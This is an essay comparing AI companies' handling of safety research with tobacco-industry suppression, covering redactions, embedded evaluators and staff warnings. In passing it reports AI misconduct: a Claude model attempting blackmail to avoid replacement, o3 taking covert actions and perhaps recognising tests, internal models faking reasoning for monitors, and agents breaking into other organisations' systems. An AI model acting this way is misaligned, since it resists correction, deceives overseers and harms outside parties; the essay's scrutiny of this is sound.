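OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind employ many of the people who study the dangers of advanced AI, and they have published results that reflect badly on their own products. Doing this research does not in itself set them apart from tobacco and oil companies, although people who reject the tobacco comparison often mention it. Philip Morris had a nicotine laboratory in the early 1980s whose scientists were ahead of most outside researchers, and Exxon's climate projections were as accurate as academic ones.

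AI companies therefore don't differ from the tobacco companies simply by employing scientists. They would differ if their managers had less power to decide what the scientists study, publish and withhold.

### The nicotine laboratory at Philip Morris

Victor DeNoble, an experimental psychologist, joined Philip Morris in Richmond, Virginia, in April 1980. The company wanted a nicotine substitute that would have the same rewarding effect on the brain without straining the heart. He testified in the government's case against the industry that he took the job because he thought he could help make cigarettes safer (*Written Direct Testimony of Victor J. DeNoble, II, Ph.D*).

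DeNoble and a colleague, Paul Mele, needed a good test of nicotine itself before they could judge the substitutes. They put rats in a chamber with two levers, one that did nothing and one that sent a dose of nicotine into the rat's vein. The rats pressed the nicotine lever more and more. Earlier researchers had used food to encourage their rats, so nobody could be sure that nicotine was the attraction, but DeNoble and Mele used no food. Rats given a drug that blocks nicotine in the brain didn't press for nicotine, while a drug that blocks it only in the rest of the body made no difference.

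This result did not prove that nicotine was addictive. DeNoble called nicotine a weak reinforcer in rats, which work much harder for cocaine, and told his managers that the lever test alone could not settle the question. But government scientists used the same test to judge whether people were likely to abuse a drug. Experts told Deseret News that the paper would have been the first and best of its kind.

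DeNoble presented the work at head office in New York in late 1982, and an executive asked why he should risk a billion-dollar industry "on rats pressing a lever". Philip Morris approved the paper in January 1983, and the journal *Psychopharmacology* accepted it after peer review. In July DeNoble's managers told him to withdraw it. He recalled hearing that head office thought the timing was wrong. Lawyers then arrived at the laboratory and spent about six months reviewing and copying its documents.

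In November 1983 the company's president came to watch the rats and asked whether their behaviour meant nicotine was addictive. A company lawyer told DeNoble not to answer. On 5 April 1984 DeNoble's manager praised the research, then closed the laboratory and told him to kill the animals. DeNoble was given to understand that the research conflicted with the industry's position in litigation.

After the two scientists left the company, they were still not free to publish, because they had signed lifelong confidentiality agreements. They presented some of the work at conferences in 1986 anyway, and a company lawyer sent a letter threatening action. They withdrew the lever paper a second time. No journal had published it when DeNoble testified about twenty years later.

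Philip Morris disputed much of this. The Los Angeles Times' *Nicotine Study Suppressed, Waxman Says* (1994) quotes its reply that virtually all industries review employees' research before publication, and that DeNoble had published five papers based on his nicotine work there. Both points may be true, but a company can allow five papers and still suppress the most important one. DeNoble testified that managers encouraged him to publish only one study. In it, rats given regular doses of nicotine behaved no differently when the doses stopped. This result was as genuine as the one from the lever experiment, but it suggested that nicotine did not cause physical dependence.

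DeNoble accepted that companies hold back research to protect a product or a patent, as drug companies do all the time. He objected to Philip Morris holding back his results just because it "didn't like what it said". The same distinction can help in judging why AI companies withhold research, since they have many trade secrets to protect.

### What AI companies publish and hold back

A system card is a report a company publishes with an AI model, describing the model's tests, risks and safeguards. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025, described a fictional scenario in which the model learned that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. The model tried to blackmail the engineer in 84% of runs, though testers had designed the scenario to leave it few other options. No cigarette maker published anything comparable about a new brand.

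In the same year, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI's o3 was better aligned than Claude in the tests, meaning that it behaved more as its developers intended. Anthropic thus helped produce a result that favoured a competitor.

Google DeepMind has been more restrictive. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had introduced a six-month delay for "strategic" papers on generative AI, and that researchers often had to persuade several colleagues before they could publish. These restrictions are ordinary commercial secrecy by DeNoble's distinction. But one employee told the newspaper that DeepMind had stopped a paper showing that Gemini was less capable or less safe than its rivals, which would be much closer to what Philip Morris did. The same employee said that DeepMind had blocked a paper about weaknesses in ChatGPT because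 it might look hostile, so managers may have wanted to avoid quarrels as well as embarrassment. A person close to the company denied that it blocks papers on security weaknesses.

The dispute at OpenAI was about research on AI and jobs. WIRED reported in December 2025 that at least two members of the company's economic research team had left. People familiar with the matter thought OpenAI had become reluctant to publish work on AI's economic harms. One of those who left, the economist Tom Cunningham, told colleagues that the team was torn between rigorous analysis and acting as an advocacy arm for its employer. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that the company should build solutions as well as publish research on hard subjects. OpenAI said it had widened the team's work.

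Neither case is as well documented as DeNoble's. Journalists relied on employees' accounts, and the public has not seen the paper on Gemini or an economic study that OpenAI refused to release. Still, both accounts concern findings that could hurt a product or its reputation now, and a company can be guarded about such findings even if it is open about the risk of extinction.

### Evaluators inside the companies

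In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began giving some outsiders much more access. Anthropic announced in October that it had given employee-like access to METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people or reveal commercial secrets. Evaluators can read that material and publish their conclusions about it.

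Anthropic gave six METR employees equipment and office space, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish but can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently.

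| | Philip Morris's laboratory, 1980 to 1984 | METR at Anthropic, autumn 2026 | OpenAI's four assessors, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the company stop publication? | Yes, even after a journal has accepted the paper | No | No, but it can request a delay |
| What can it remove? | Anything | Non-public information | Confidential information |
| Do readers learn that something is missing? | No | Yes, METR can disclose redactions and whether its findings depended on them | METR disclosed an earlier removal, in 2025 |

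The new arrangements also give evaluators more time. OpenAI has supported outside tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4, but the tests have often been rushed. miclchen notes in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* that METR did most of its work on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a single week in February 2025. In April 2026, the evaluator SecureBio had eight days to test two versions of GPT-5.5.

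METR's team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October 2026, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The team amounted to about two and a half full-time people and held some fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, although 1.3 or 3 times that rate wouldn't have surprised them. They did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

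Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could share its main conclusions freely, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also said that much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations, so other researchers might have reached a different conclusion if they had been able to see it.

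DeNoble's distinction is hard to apply here. A company's methods for speeding up its research are trade secrets, and publishing them could help others build dangerous systems sooner. But the speed of that research is itself one of the dangers, so Anthropic has a legitimate reason to hide the facts the public would need to judge the risk.

METR also compared the public and private versions of a risk report that Anthropic issued in August. The public version said AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version added a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought more likely to be too high than too low, and that the company still considered a figure above two plausible. From numbers in the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speedup by a factor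 of 1.97.

Manufactured doubt begins with a gap like this between what a company knows and what it tells the public. This gap is small, because both versions put the best estimate below two, but the missing sentence would have made the report more worrying. It also concerned something Anthropic was supposed to act on. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought Anthropic had plausibly already crossed its own early warning threshold.

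An evaluator that Anthropic had allowed to read the private report disclosed the gap to the public about three months later. Philip Morris kept the lever study from the public for more than ten years, until a congressman released it.

Some critics think METR is too close to Anthropic to be a check on it. In September, Gyges (2026) wrote in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR had too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it had. METR has acknowledged that it shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and that some of its own employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would disqualify many of those employees. METR took no payment for the November assessment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

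METR has since contradicted Anthropic in public, which is evidence of its independence. But its findings did not stop Anthropic from selling any product. The arrangement will face a harder test if METR concludes that a profitable model is unsafe, because Anthropic could then end METR's access.

Redactions on this scale are new. For an earlier assessment in February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where it says otherwise, nobody redacted anything important to its conclusions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) drew on five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of an earlier risk report. Evaluators who see more secrets will have more to leave out, so the increase doesn't by itself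 show that Anthropic has become less open.

A small redaction can also matter. In 2025 OpenAI had METR remove a comparison between a published paper and its confidential draft (METR, 2025). The removal didn't change METR's conclusions, but METR had used the comparison to discuss how OpenAI responded to a recommendation to define its danger thresholds more clearly.

### How true results can mislead

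In 1954 the tobacco industry's research committee sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers a pamphlet emphasising studies that suited the industry. In *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018) call one part of this method selective sharing, which means passing on only the genuine results that favour one conclusion. They built a mathematical model to test whether it could work even if every scientist was honest.

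The scientists in the model run experiments, share their results with colleagues and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. Policymakers run no experiments and hear from some of the scientists and from a propagandist, who reads every study and passes on only the ones that point to the wrong answer.

Suppose a product does harm in 60% of trials, and each study consists of ten trials. By chance, some studies will find harm in four trials or fewer. The probability of that is:

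> P(4 or fewer) = the sum, for i = 0 to 4, of [10! / (i! × (10 − i)!)] × 0.6^i × 0.4^(10 − i) ≈ 0.166

So about 17 studies in every 100 will find harm in fewer than half of their trials, with an average of 3.6 trials out of ten. A policymaker who read only those 17 would think that the product did harm about 36% of the time, though nobody had falsified or exaggerated a result.

Hearing directly from scientists helps policymakers. In this example of the model, they are deciding whether the product does harm in 60% of trials or in 40%. A study's weight depends on the number of trials that show harm minus the number that don't. An average study has six trials that show harm and four that don't, so it scores +2, while an average misleading study scores about −2.8. The 17 misleading studies therefore score about −47 in total, and a policymaker would need to hear of roughly 24 average studies to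 cancel them out. A policymaker who hears from 20 of the 100 scientists will tend to drift towards the wrong answer, while one who hears from 30 will tend to drift towards the right one.

Small studies make the propagandist's job easier. If each study had 100 trials instead of ten, fewer than 2% of studies would find harm in less than half their trials. Adding scientists can also help the propagandist, who gets more misleading studies to choose from while policymakers still listen to the same few people. Weatherall and colleagues also replaced the propagandist with a journalist who reported one study from each side. Policymakers still moved towards the truth, but more slowly than if the journalist had picked studies at random.

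A company can also run its own studies and publish only the favourable ones, which Weatherall and colleagues call biased production. This works best when each study is as small as possible. With enough money for 1,000 trials of the product in the example, the company could run 1,000 studies of one trial each and publish the 400 or so that found no harm.

The policymakers in the model don't suspect that anyone has selected their evidence, whereas a real official who knew that a tobacco company had chosen the studies would probably discount them. The model therefore shows that selective sharing can work, but not how much delay it caused in the case of smoking. Weatherall and colleagues rely on historians for that.

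The best protection in the model, hearing from many independent scientists, is less available for AI. Any researcher could buy cigarettes and test the tar on mice. Outsiders can test an AI system after its release, but before then only the company and the people it invites can test it, and only the company knows how many tests it left out of the system card. Nobody has shown that an AI company reports only its best safety results, but a system card that did so would look much the same as one that reported every test.

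### Choosing the scientists

A company can shift a field's conclusions without choosing among results. In 2017 the philosophers Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner described industrial selection, in which a company funds or hires honest researchers whose methods or views already suit it, then leaves them alone. With the extra money, the researchers publish more papers, run larger studies and train more students, who tend to use the same methods.

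Their example is a group of heart drugs. Some scientists judged the drugs by whether they reduced irregular heartbeats, a reasonable stand-in for what patients cared about, and found that they worked very well. Others later counted deaths and found that the drugs substantially increased them. Manufacturers had funded only the first kind of study.

Suppose ten laboratories each publish two papers a year, and five of them use the method that favours the company. If the company's money lets those five publish six papers a year each, their share of new papers rises from half to three-quarters. These larger laboratories will also train most of the candidates to replace retiring scientists. All of this can happen without fraud and without any scientist changing their mind.

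Research that serves an industry's interests may still be correct. Weatherall and colleagues mention that the tobacco industry supported Wilhelm Hueper's work on asbestos and lung cancer. Asbestos does cause lung cancer, which made the research useful to an industry that wanted people to think about causes other than smoking.

Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues apply these ideas to technology companies, chiefly Meta, in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025). They think the problem is worse in tech than in most industries because the companies own the data. It is as if only oil companies could measure the climate, and had good legal reasons to keep the measurements private. Scientists at technology companies generally work under confidentiality agreements and need approval to publish.

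Their examples include choices about statistics. In one study of how Facebook affected well-being, Meta's researchers counted a benefit as significant if a result that large would occur by chance less than 10% of the time. Joint studies with academics on the 2020 American election used a much stricter standard. In one of them, votes for Donald Trump appeared to fall by 2.6% when people left the platform. The probability of getting such a result by chance alone was 1.5%, but it rose to 7.6% after a correction for the number of tests, and the result no longer counted as significant. The correction was good practice, and any bias came from using a lenient standard for a benefit and a strict one for a possible harm.

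Bak-Coleman and colleagues use the term "performative collaboration" for joint research that serves a company's image more than it serves science. In the election studies, the academic leaders already had ties to Meta, and Meta had to approve every experimental design. An independent observer called the arrangement "independence by permission". The phrase also fits METR's position at Anthropic fairly well, but METR has the right to say publicly that its findings depend on evidence it can't publish, the one protection those academics lacked.

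They offer less evidence about AI. Their main case is Timnit Gebru, whom they say Google fired for refusing to retract a paper on the problems of large language models. Google maintained that Gebru had resigned. They also infer from a few leaks that technology companies are hiding much more. That is plausible, but no one can judge from leaks how much research a company has done and never released.

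### Which results an AI company would favour

Tobacco companies wanted every result to make cigarettes look safer. AI companies have more mixed motives, because a dangerous ability may also impress customers.

| Result | Why a company might want to publish it | Why it might not |
|---|---|---|
| The model has a dangerous ability | It suggests that the model is powerful | It may trigger the company's own safety rules, or a law |
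| The model is weaker than its rivals | It makes strict rules look unnecessary | It discourages customers and investors |
| A safeguard works | It supports the decision to release the model | It may show attackers what they have to get around |
| A safeguard fails | It shows candour and helps others to fix the problem | It may delay a release or help someone to sue |

The most convenient finding for a company combines an alarming ability with a reassuring safeguard. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research reported that o3 had taken covert actions, such as withholding information it was supposed to give, in 13% of their tests. After special training the figure fell to 0.4%. Both figures may be accurate, though the researchers warned that the drop might be partly due to the model getting better at recognising tests. But someone who read only studies like this would conclude that the models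 are formidable and that the companies are learning to control them.

DeepMind's alleged decision to block the Gemini paper also fits, whether the paper showed Gemini to be less capable than its rivals, and so less impressive, or less safe, and so less reassuring. The blackmail result fits less well, because it was a failure of Anthropic's own training and Anthropic published it without a fix. Still, stories about a scheming model may have made Claude sound clever.

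Anthropic's August report left out the possibility that AI might already have doubled the speed of the company's research, though including it would have made the company look powerful. The omission is evidence that companies don't always exaggerate what their models can do. An early warning threshold could explain it. A frightening ability is good publicity until it obliges the company to do something expensive, so the temptation to play down a result should be strongest just below a threshold, which is also where outside evaluators are most useful.

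Industrial selection could affect which remedies researchers study. A company building advanced AI will mostly hire people who want to make it safer while the work continues. People who think the only safe course is to stop are less likely to apply or to be hired. The companies also control access to the most capable models, so researchers who want to use them have a reason to choose questions the companies find acceptable. The field may then produce a lot of honest research on training and monitoring models, and much less on whether anyone should build them. Nobody has measured this effect in AI safety research, and companies also have an innocent reason to hire people who can improve their products.

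Bak-Coleman and colleagues suggest that governments could require companies to disclose which experiments they run on people, even if the results stay private. The same rule would help with safety tests, because readers would treat 17 published results differently if they knew the company had run 100 tests. An evaluator working inside the company could publish the total without revealing how the company trained the model.

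## What does it show that staff believe the warnings?

The tobacco campaign relied on people who publicly denied what they privately accepted. Many people at frontier AI companies seem to believe their own warnings, and the companies' defenders often cite this as the simplest reason to reject the comparison.

Employees who sincerely believe the warnings may be wrong, or may have picked up the belief from colleagues, so their sincerity alone does not make the belief evidence that AI is dangerous. Nor does it mean the belief controls what the company does, because most employees have no say in what it builds.

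### What people said in private or at a cost

A statement is good evidence that the speaker believes it when someone who didn't believe it would have been unlikely to make it. This is usually because the speaker stood to lose by making it or thought the public would never hear it.

Altman gave up very little by warning publicly about AI in 2015. He called superhuman AI the greatest threat to humanity, and newellstreet's *On AI Doom* quotes a remark he reportedly made that it would probably end the world but that there would be great companies in the meantime. He could have made that joke whether or not he was frightened. The date is more informative than the wording, because Altman had no AI product to advertise before OpenAI existed, although he ran a firm that invested in start-ups.

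Altman's emails are better evidence, because he wasn't writing for the public. The founders' correspondence became public in the dispute over Musk's 2024 lawsuit, which accused OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit mission. On 25 May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He was, however, writing to a rich man who already feared AI and might pay for the project. In September 2017 two other founders, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, told Musk that they shared his fear that Hassabis could create an AI dictatorship, but didn't want Musk to be able to become a dictator either. Their fear in that email was about who would control AI, which is a reason to build it first as well as a reason to be careful.

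Other documents from the case are less flattering. In January 2016 Sutskever wrote that OpenAI would not need to share its science once it got closer to building advanced AI, but that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being because it helped with recruitment. In a private note from 2017, Brockman wondered what would make him a billion dollars. These documents show that the founders thought about money and that at least one of them saw that a principled public position could be useful. They are still less damning than the tobacco files, which show executives privately accepting what they denied in public.

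Daniel Kokotajlo took a larger risk. When he left OpenAI in 2024, the company asked him to promise never to criticise it. He refused, although he stood to lose shares he had already earned. The New York Times put their value at about $1.7 million, and they made up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later dropped the condition and he kept the shares, but he could not have counted on that when he refused.

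In June of that year Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of AI companies, 11 of the 13 from OpenAI, published a letter asking for a "right to warn" the public. They wrote that AI companies had little obligation to share what they knew about the risks, and listed human extinction among those risks. They asked the companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism and not to retaliate against people who speak out. Six signed anonymously, including four who still worked at OpenAI. Anonymity made signing safer, but people who were talking up the danger to help their employer would have had little reason to hide their names from the company.

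### Coxon's resignation and the replies

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and wrote on X that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He was also leaving the AI industry, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). He had worked at Anthropic for four months and left two months before he would have received his first shares, according to *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026). He told Mills that he therefore had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. That is true, but he still owned shares in OpenAI, where he had worked before.

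According to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), sceptics questioned his motives because the Wall Street Journal published an interview 18 minutes before his first post. Planning the publicity doesn't make a person insincere. His short time at the company matters more, because it limits what he could have learned there. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that he feared it would have to.

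Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend), replied within hours that Coxon was right. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his estimate of a more than 10% chance that AI will kill all humans within the next decade. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. The percentage got most of the attention, but the admission about the plan was probably harder to make, because alignment is Hubinger's own job and his employer was about to sell shares to the public.

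Samuel Marks, who also leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected more posts. Anna Wang, who had moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, called Coxon's view common among her peers. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI said he didn't know how likely literal extinction was but found the current pace terrifying. Drake Thomas of Anthropic wrote that he would give up his equity for a 1% better chance of survival. Zeteo asked whether he and his colleagues would still say so once the share sale had made them rich.

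Later that month Palisade Research, a nonprofit that campaigns about AI risk, released video testimonials. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more. Nanda had also signed the 2024 letter under his own name. Palisade looked for worried people, so the videos don't show how many of their colleagues agree.

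Evidence from larger groups of employees tends to involve less personal sacrifice or to be harder to check. More than 1,300 employees signed the July statement on pacing AI research, and Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, noted in his newsletter that the signatories included chief scientists and co-founders. An employee gives up little by signing something the boss has signed. In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen unnamed sources in reporting that many employees no longer believed the companies' strongest internal models could be safely released. These sources gain no public credit for speaking out, but readers can't tell what jobs they do or how typical they are.

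The examples of Kokotajlo, Coxon and Hubinger make it very unlikely that the researchers are pretending to be afraid. The evidence that the executives are sincere is weaker, because few of them have given up anything over the risks they warn about.

### Money, hiring and rank

Employees' shares could reward or discourage warnings about AI, depending on whether the warnings raise or lower the company's value. The shares may have more influence on employees' belief that the company should carry on. Few people find it easy to conclude that the work making them rich should stop. An employee can sincerely believe both that AI might kill everyone and that Anthropic should build it, but the second belief deserves more suspicion because it serves the employee's financial interest.

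Hiring also affects how many staff believe the warnings. Anthropic has presented itself since 2021 as the company most worried about safety, so worried people apply to it. Coxon's account suggests that this form of industrial selection has an effect. Nolan reports him saying that OpenAI's staff had not deeply absorbed what was at stake for civilisation, while Anthropic's understood it well. The two companies were building models of broadly similar power, so if fear came mainly from what people saw those models do, we would expect the staff at both to be about equally afraid.

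People who describe the executives disagree. Marks wrote that more senior employees tend to be more concerned. Several people who spoke to Mills for the November article felt that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and feared they would put profit first. Both accounts could be right if Marks had senior researchers in mind, or if employees judge executives by what those executives decide rather than what they feel. Either way, an analyst can't infer the beliefs of whoever approves the budget from Hubinger's.

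### Whether the belief is evidence of danger

Bayes' rule shows how much a frightened employee should change an outsider's mind:

> new odds of danger = old odds × (chance of hearing the warning if the danger is real ÷ chance of hearing it if the danger is not real)

Suppose, using invented figures, that a reader puts the probability of catastrophe at 5%. A company recruits people who are already afraid, so the chance that its staff will warn of catastrophe is 90% if the danger is real and 80% if it isn't. Hearing the warning should raise the reader's estimate only to about 5.6%.

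Suppose an employee thought the danger was a silly idea when they joined the company, but changed their mind after working with the models. If the chance of this happening is 40% when the danger is real and 5% when it isn't, a reader who started with a 5% estimate of the danger should raise it to about 30%. The employee's warning is much stronger evidence than one from someone who already believed in the danger when they joined. A hundred more warnings from people with the same background would add little, because whatever misled one of them might have misled them all.

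Much of the September testimony came from people who already held these opinions. Hubinger was already working on alignment when he gave his figure, which is close to what outsiders had said. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers that Nolan cites, the typical answer was 5% for extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when asked specifically about losing control of AI. Hubinger's estimate is more alarming because he expects the danger within ten years, but it doesn't suggest that people inside Anthropic have discovered something that would astonish everyone else.

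Coxon's fear was mostly a forecast too. According to Zeteo, he told CNN that he was scared by the idea of AI making itself more intelligent, not by today's models. An outsider can assess that argument nearly as well as he can.

Some people seem to have changed their minds. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the events of the last few months had convinced him that investing in safety was not enough and that companies also had to improve their models more slowly. VandeHei and Allen talked to dozens of people at Anthropic and OpenAI and found them increasingly frightened. Part of the reason was the attack on Hugging Face, which is public knowledge. Anyone who has already raised their estimate of the risk because of that attack would be counting it twice if they raised it again because the attack scared the staff.

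Employees are most useful when they describe something outsiders haven't seen. The people who spoke to Mills in November said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning, or wrote a false version of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. Evaluators working inside the companies could check that observation, but nobody can check a 10% chance of extinction in the same way.

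### Whether the belief governs the company

A belief can be sincere without being well founded, and well founded without having any influence.

| Case | Sincere? | Good evidence of danger? | Did it govern the company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victor DeNoble's work on nicotine at Philip Morris, 1983 | Yes | Yes: he had run the experiments, though they didn't settle the question | No: managers withdrew the paper and closed the laboratory |
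| OpenAI's fear that people would misuse GPT-2, 2019 | Apparently | Weak: the company later saw no strong evidence of misuse | Yes, for nine months |
| Evan Hubinger's fear of superintelligence at Anthropic, 2026 | Apparently | In part: an informed opinion, but a personal estimate | In part: the company has delayed some training but continues to build |

OpenAI's treatment of its own safety researchers resembles the first row. Jan Leike, who co-led its team on controlling superintelligence, resigned in May 2024, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He said the team had struggled to get enough computing power. OpenAI could give that computing power to other teams without anyone doubting that Leike was sincere. Researchers in the Palisade videos described a milder version of the same problem, saying that their companies celebrated people who built new models more than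 people who urged caution.

Both companies did change course in 2026. They paused some of their work after their models broke into other organisations' systems, and Anthropic told Mills that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. But Nolan reports that on 28 August, less than two months after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, its best public model. Both companies released new models in September, the same month that Amodei and Altman called for a slower pace.

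In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts for the sake of argument that Amodei's concern is genuine, but still doesn't want him to decide how fast AI should advance. He argues that technologies tend to develop in whatever direction makes money, and that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors while it prepared to sell shares. Proof of Amodei's sincerity wouldn't answer this objection, because a worried chief executive still has customers and investors to satisfy and a rival a few months behind.

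### Where sincerity matters most

Sincerity matters most when the accusation is deliberate deception. To win *United States v. Philip Morris*, the government had to prove that the tobacco companies took part in fraud, which requires intent. A company that repeats a falsehood its officers believe may be careless and may have to compensate people, but it hasn't defrauded them.

In her 2006 ruling, Judge Gladys Kessler spent hundreds of pages on what the tobacco companies knew. In 1963, for example, the general counsel of Brown & Williamson wrote that the company was in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug. In 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies told Congress under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive.

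A lawyer's memo from 1963 doesn't by itself prove what a chief executive thought 31 years later. The companies raised this kind of objection on appeal, arguing that Kessler had combined one employee's knowledge with another's statement. The D.C. Circuit found enough evidence to infer that the people behind the statements had known the truth.

The same test applies to warnings about AI. If Amodei believes that AI could cause a catastrophe, his warning is not a deception, even if AI turns out to be harmless and even if the warning made Anthropic richer. The evidence from staff therefore seriously weakens the claim that the warnings are a confidence trick.

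Staff belief in the warnings does not clear a company of manufacturing doubt if it reassures people, and may even count against it. Manufactured doubt consists of reassurance from people who know better, so proof that a company's staff are frightened would help make the case. If Anthropic told regulators next year that it had alignment under control, Hubinger's post would be strong evidence against it, unless the company could show that something had changed.

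Coxon made a claim of this kind that has had less attention than his prediction. He wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible", but that he heard the same people express fear in private. As with Exxon, the private estimate he describes is worse than the public one. He gave no names or documents, and people may sound calmer in an interview than in private without trying to mislead anyone. But internal messages could confirm his claim.

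Amodei has gone further. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) takes its headline from an interview in which he said that "for too long the industry lied" about AI's risks. Lying requires knowing the truth, so the head of an AI company is accusing the industry of exactly what Kessler found in the tobacco industry, although he names no one in the quotation.

Nolan also writes that executives from both companies have said safety and capability do not inherently conflict, because more powerful models usually follow users' intentions better. Someone frightened of AI could honestly believe that. Investigators would need to know what each executive thought when they said it. Hubinger's fears about superintelligence are not evidence of that, just as they would not be evidence in court of what OpenAI knew about suicidal teenagers.

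### Whether belief makes it worse to continue

Some critics accept that the staff are sincere and think their sincerity counts against them. Newport, in *Dear AI Companies*, imagines Ford announcing that its pickup trucks might soon burst into flames and that it can do nothing as long as less cautious carmakers exist. Newport argues that if AI companies don't believe their warnings, they are frightening millions of people for money, and if they do, the only moral response is to stop at once and try to make everybody else stop.

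The law makes a similar distinction. Someone who fails to notice a danger is usually guilty of negligence at most, while someone who notices it and goes ahead without good reason is reckless, which is worse. The evidence that Anthropic's staff believe the warnings clears them of deception, but it is also evidence that they know what they are risking. A cigarette executive who believed smoking was safe would be less to blame than an AI executive who thinks the work has a one in ten chance of killing everyone and continues it.

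Newport does not think the danger is real. In a later essay, *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport argues that nobody knows how to build superintelligence, but people who believe humanity's fate depends on winning a race to it stop caring about smaller damage along the way. The essay's example is the experiment that led to the Hugging Face attack. Newport's confidence about the technology has looked less secure since November, when an unreleased version of Claude helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. But the moral argument doesn't depend on whether Newport is right about the technology, just as firing into a crowd with a gun you believe is loaded is terrible even if the gun is empty.

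The companies reply that they have a good reason to continue, because a less careful rival would take their place if they stopped. Amodei wrote in September that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) adds that the risk depends on how developers train, test and restrain their models. This argument is stronger for AI companies than it would have been for a cigarette maker. If Philip Morris had closed, smokers would have switched brands, but its staying in business did not make cigarettes any safer.

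Whether the reply succeeds depends on a comparison. A careful company lowers the overall risk by taking part when:

> chance that it leads the field × (risk if a rival leads − risk if it leads) > extra risk caused by one more competitor

Suppose, again with invented figures, that the most careful company in the race has a 40% chance of leading, and that the risk of catastrophe is 8% if it leads and 15% if a rival does. Taking part lowers the overall risk by 40% of seven percentage points, or 2.8 points. But one more strong competitor also makes every company hurry. If that adds three points to the risk whoever leads, the careful company has raised the overall risk by joining.

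The founding of OpenAI and Anthropic is some reason to worry about adding a competitor. Altman proposed OpenAI in 2015 so that somebody other than Google would develop advanced AI first. Six years later, people who had left OpenAI started Anthropic, hoping to set a better example. Both now compete with Google and each other, and Amodei himself warns that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom. Perhaps the race would have been just as fast without them, with worse people leading it. The companies are badly placed to judge whether this is true, because if it isn't, they should close.

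The dilemma also leaves out the options between stopping alone and continuing. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, told Reuters that the companies exaggerate how much their problem is one of coordination, and that people doing something very dangerous should "just slow down". *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) proposes pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and using the time to negotiate a slowdown with China. If the talks failed and China was determined to race, American companies would resume, but only as fast as they had to. The rivalry argument is compatible with this plan, since it justifies staying only slightly ahead of a careless competitor.

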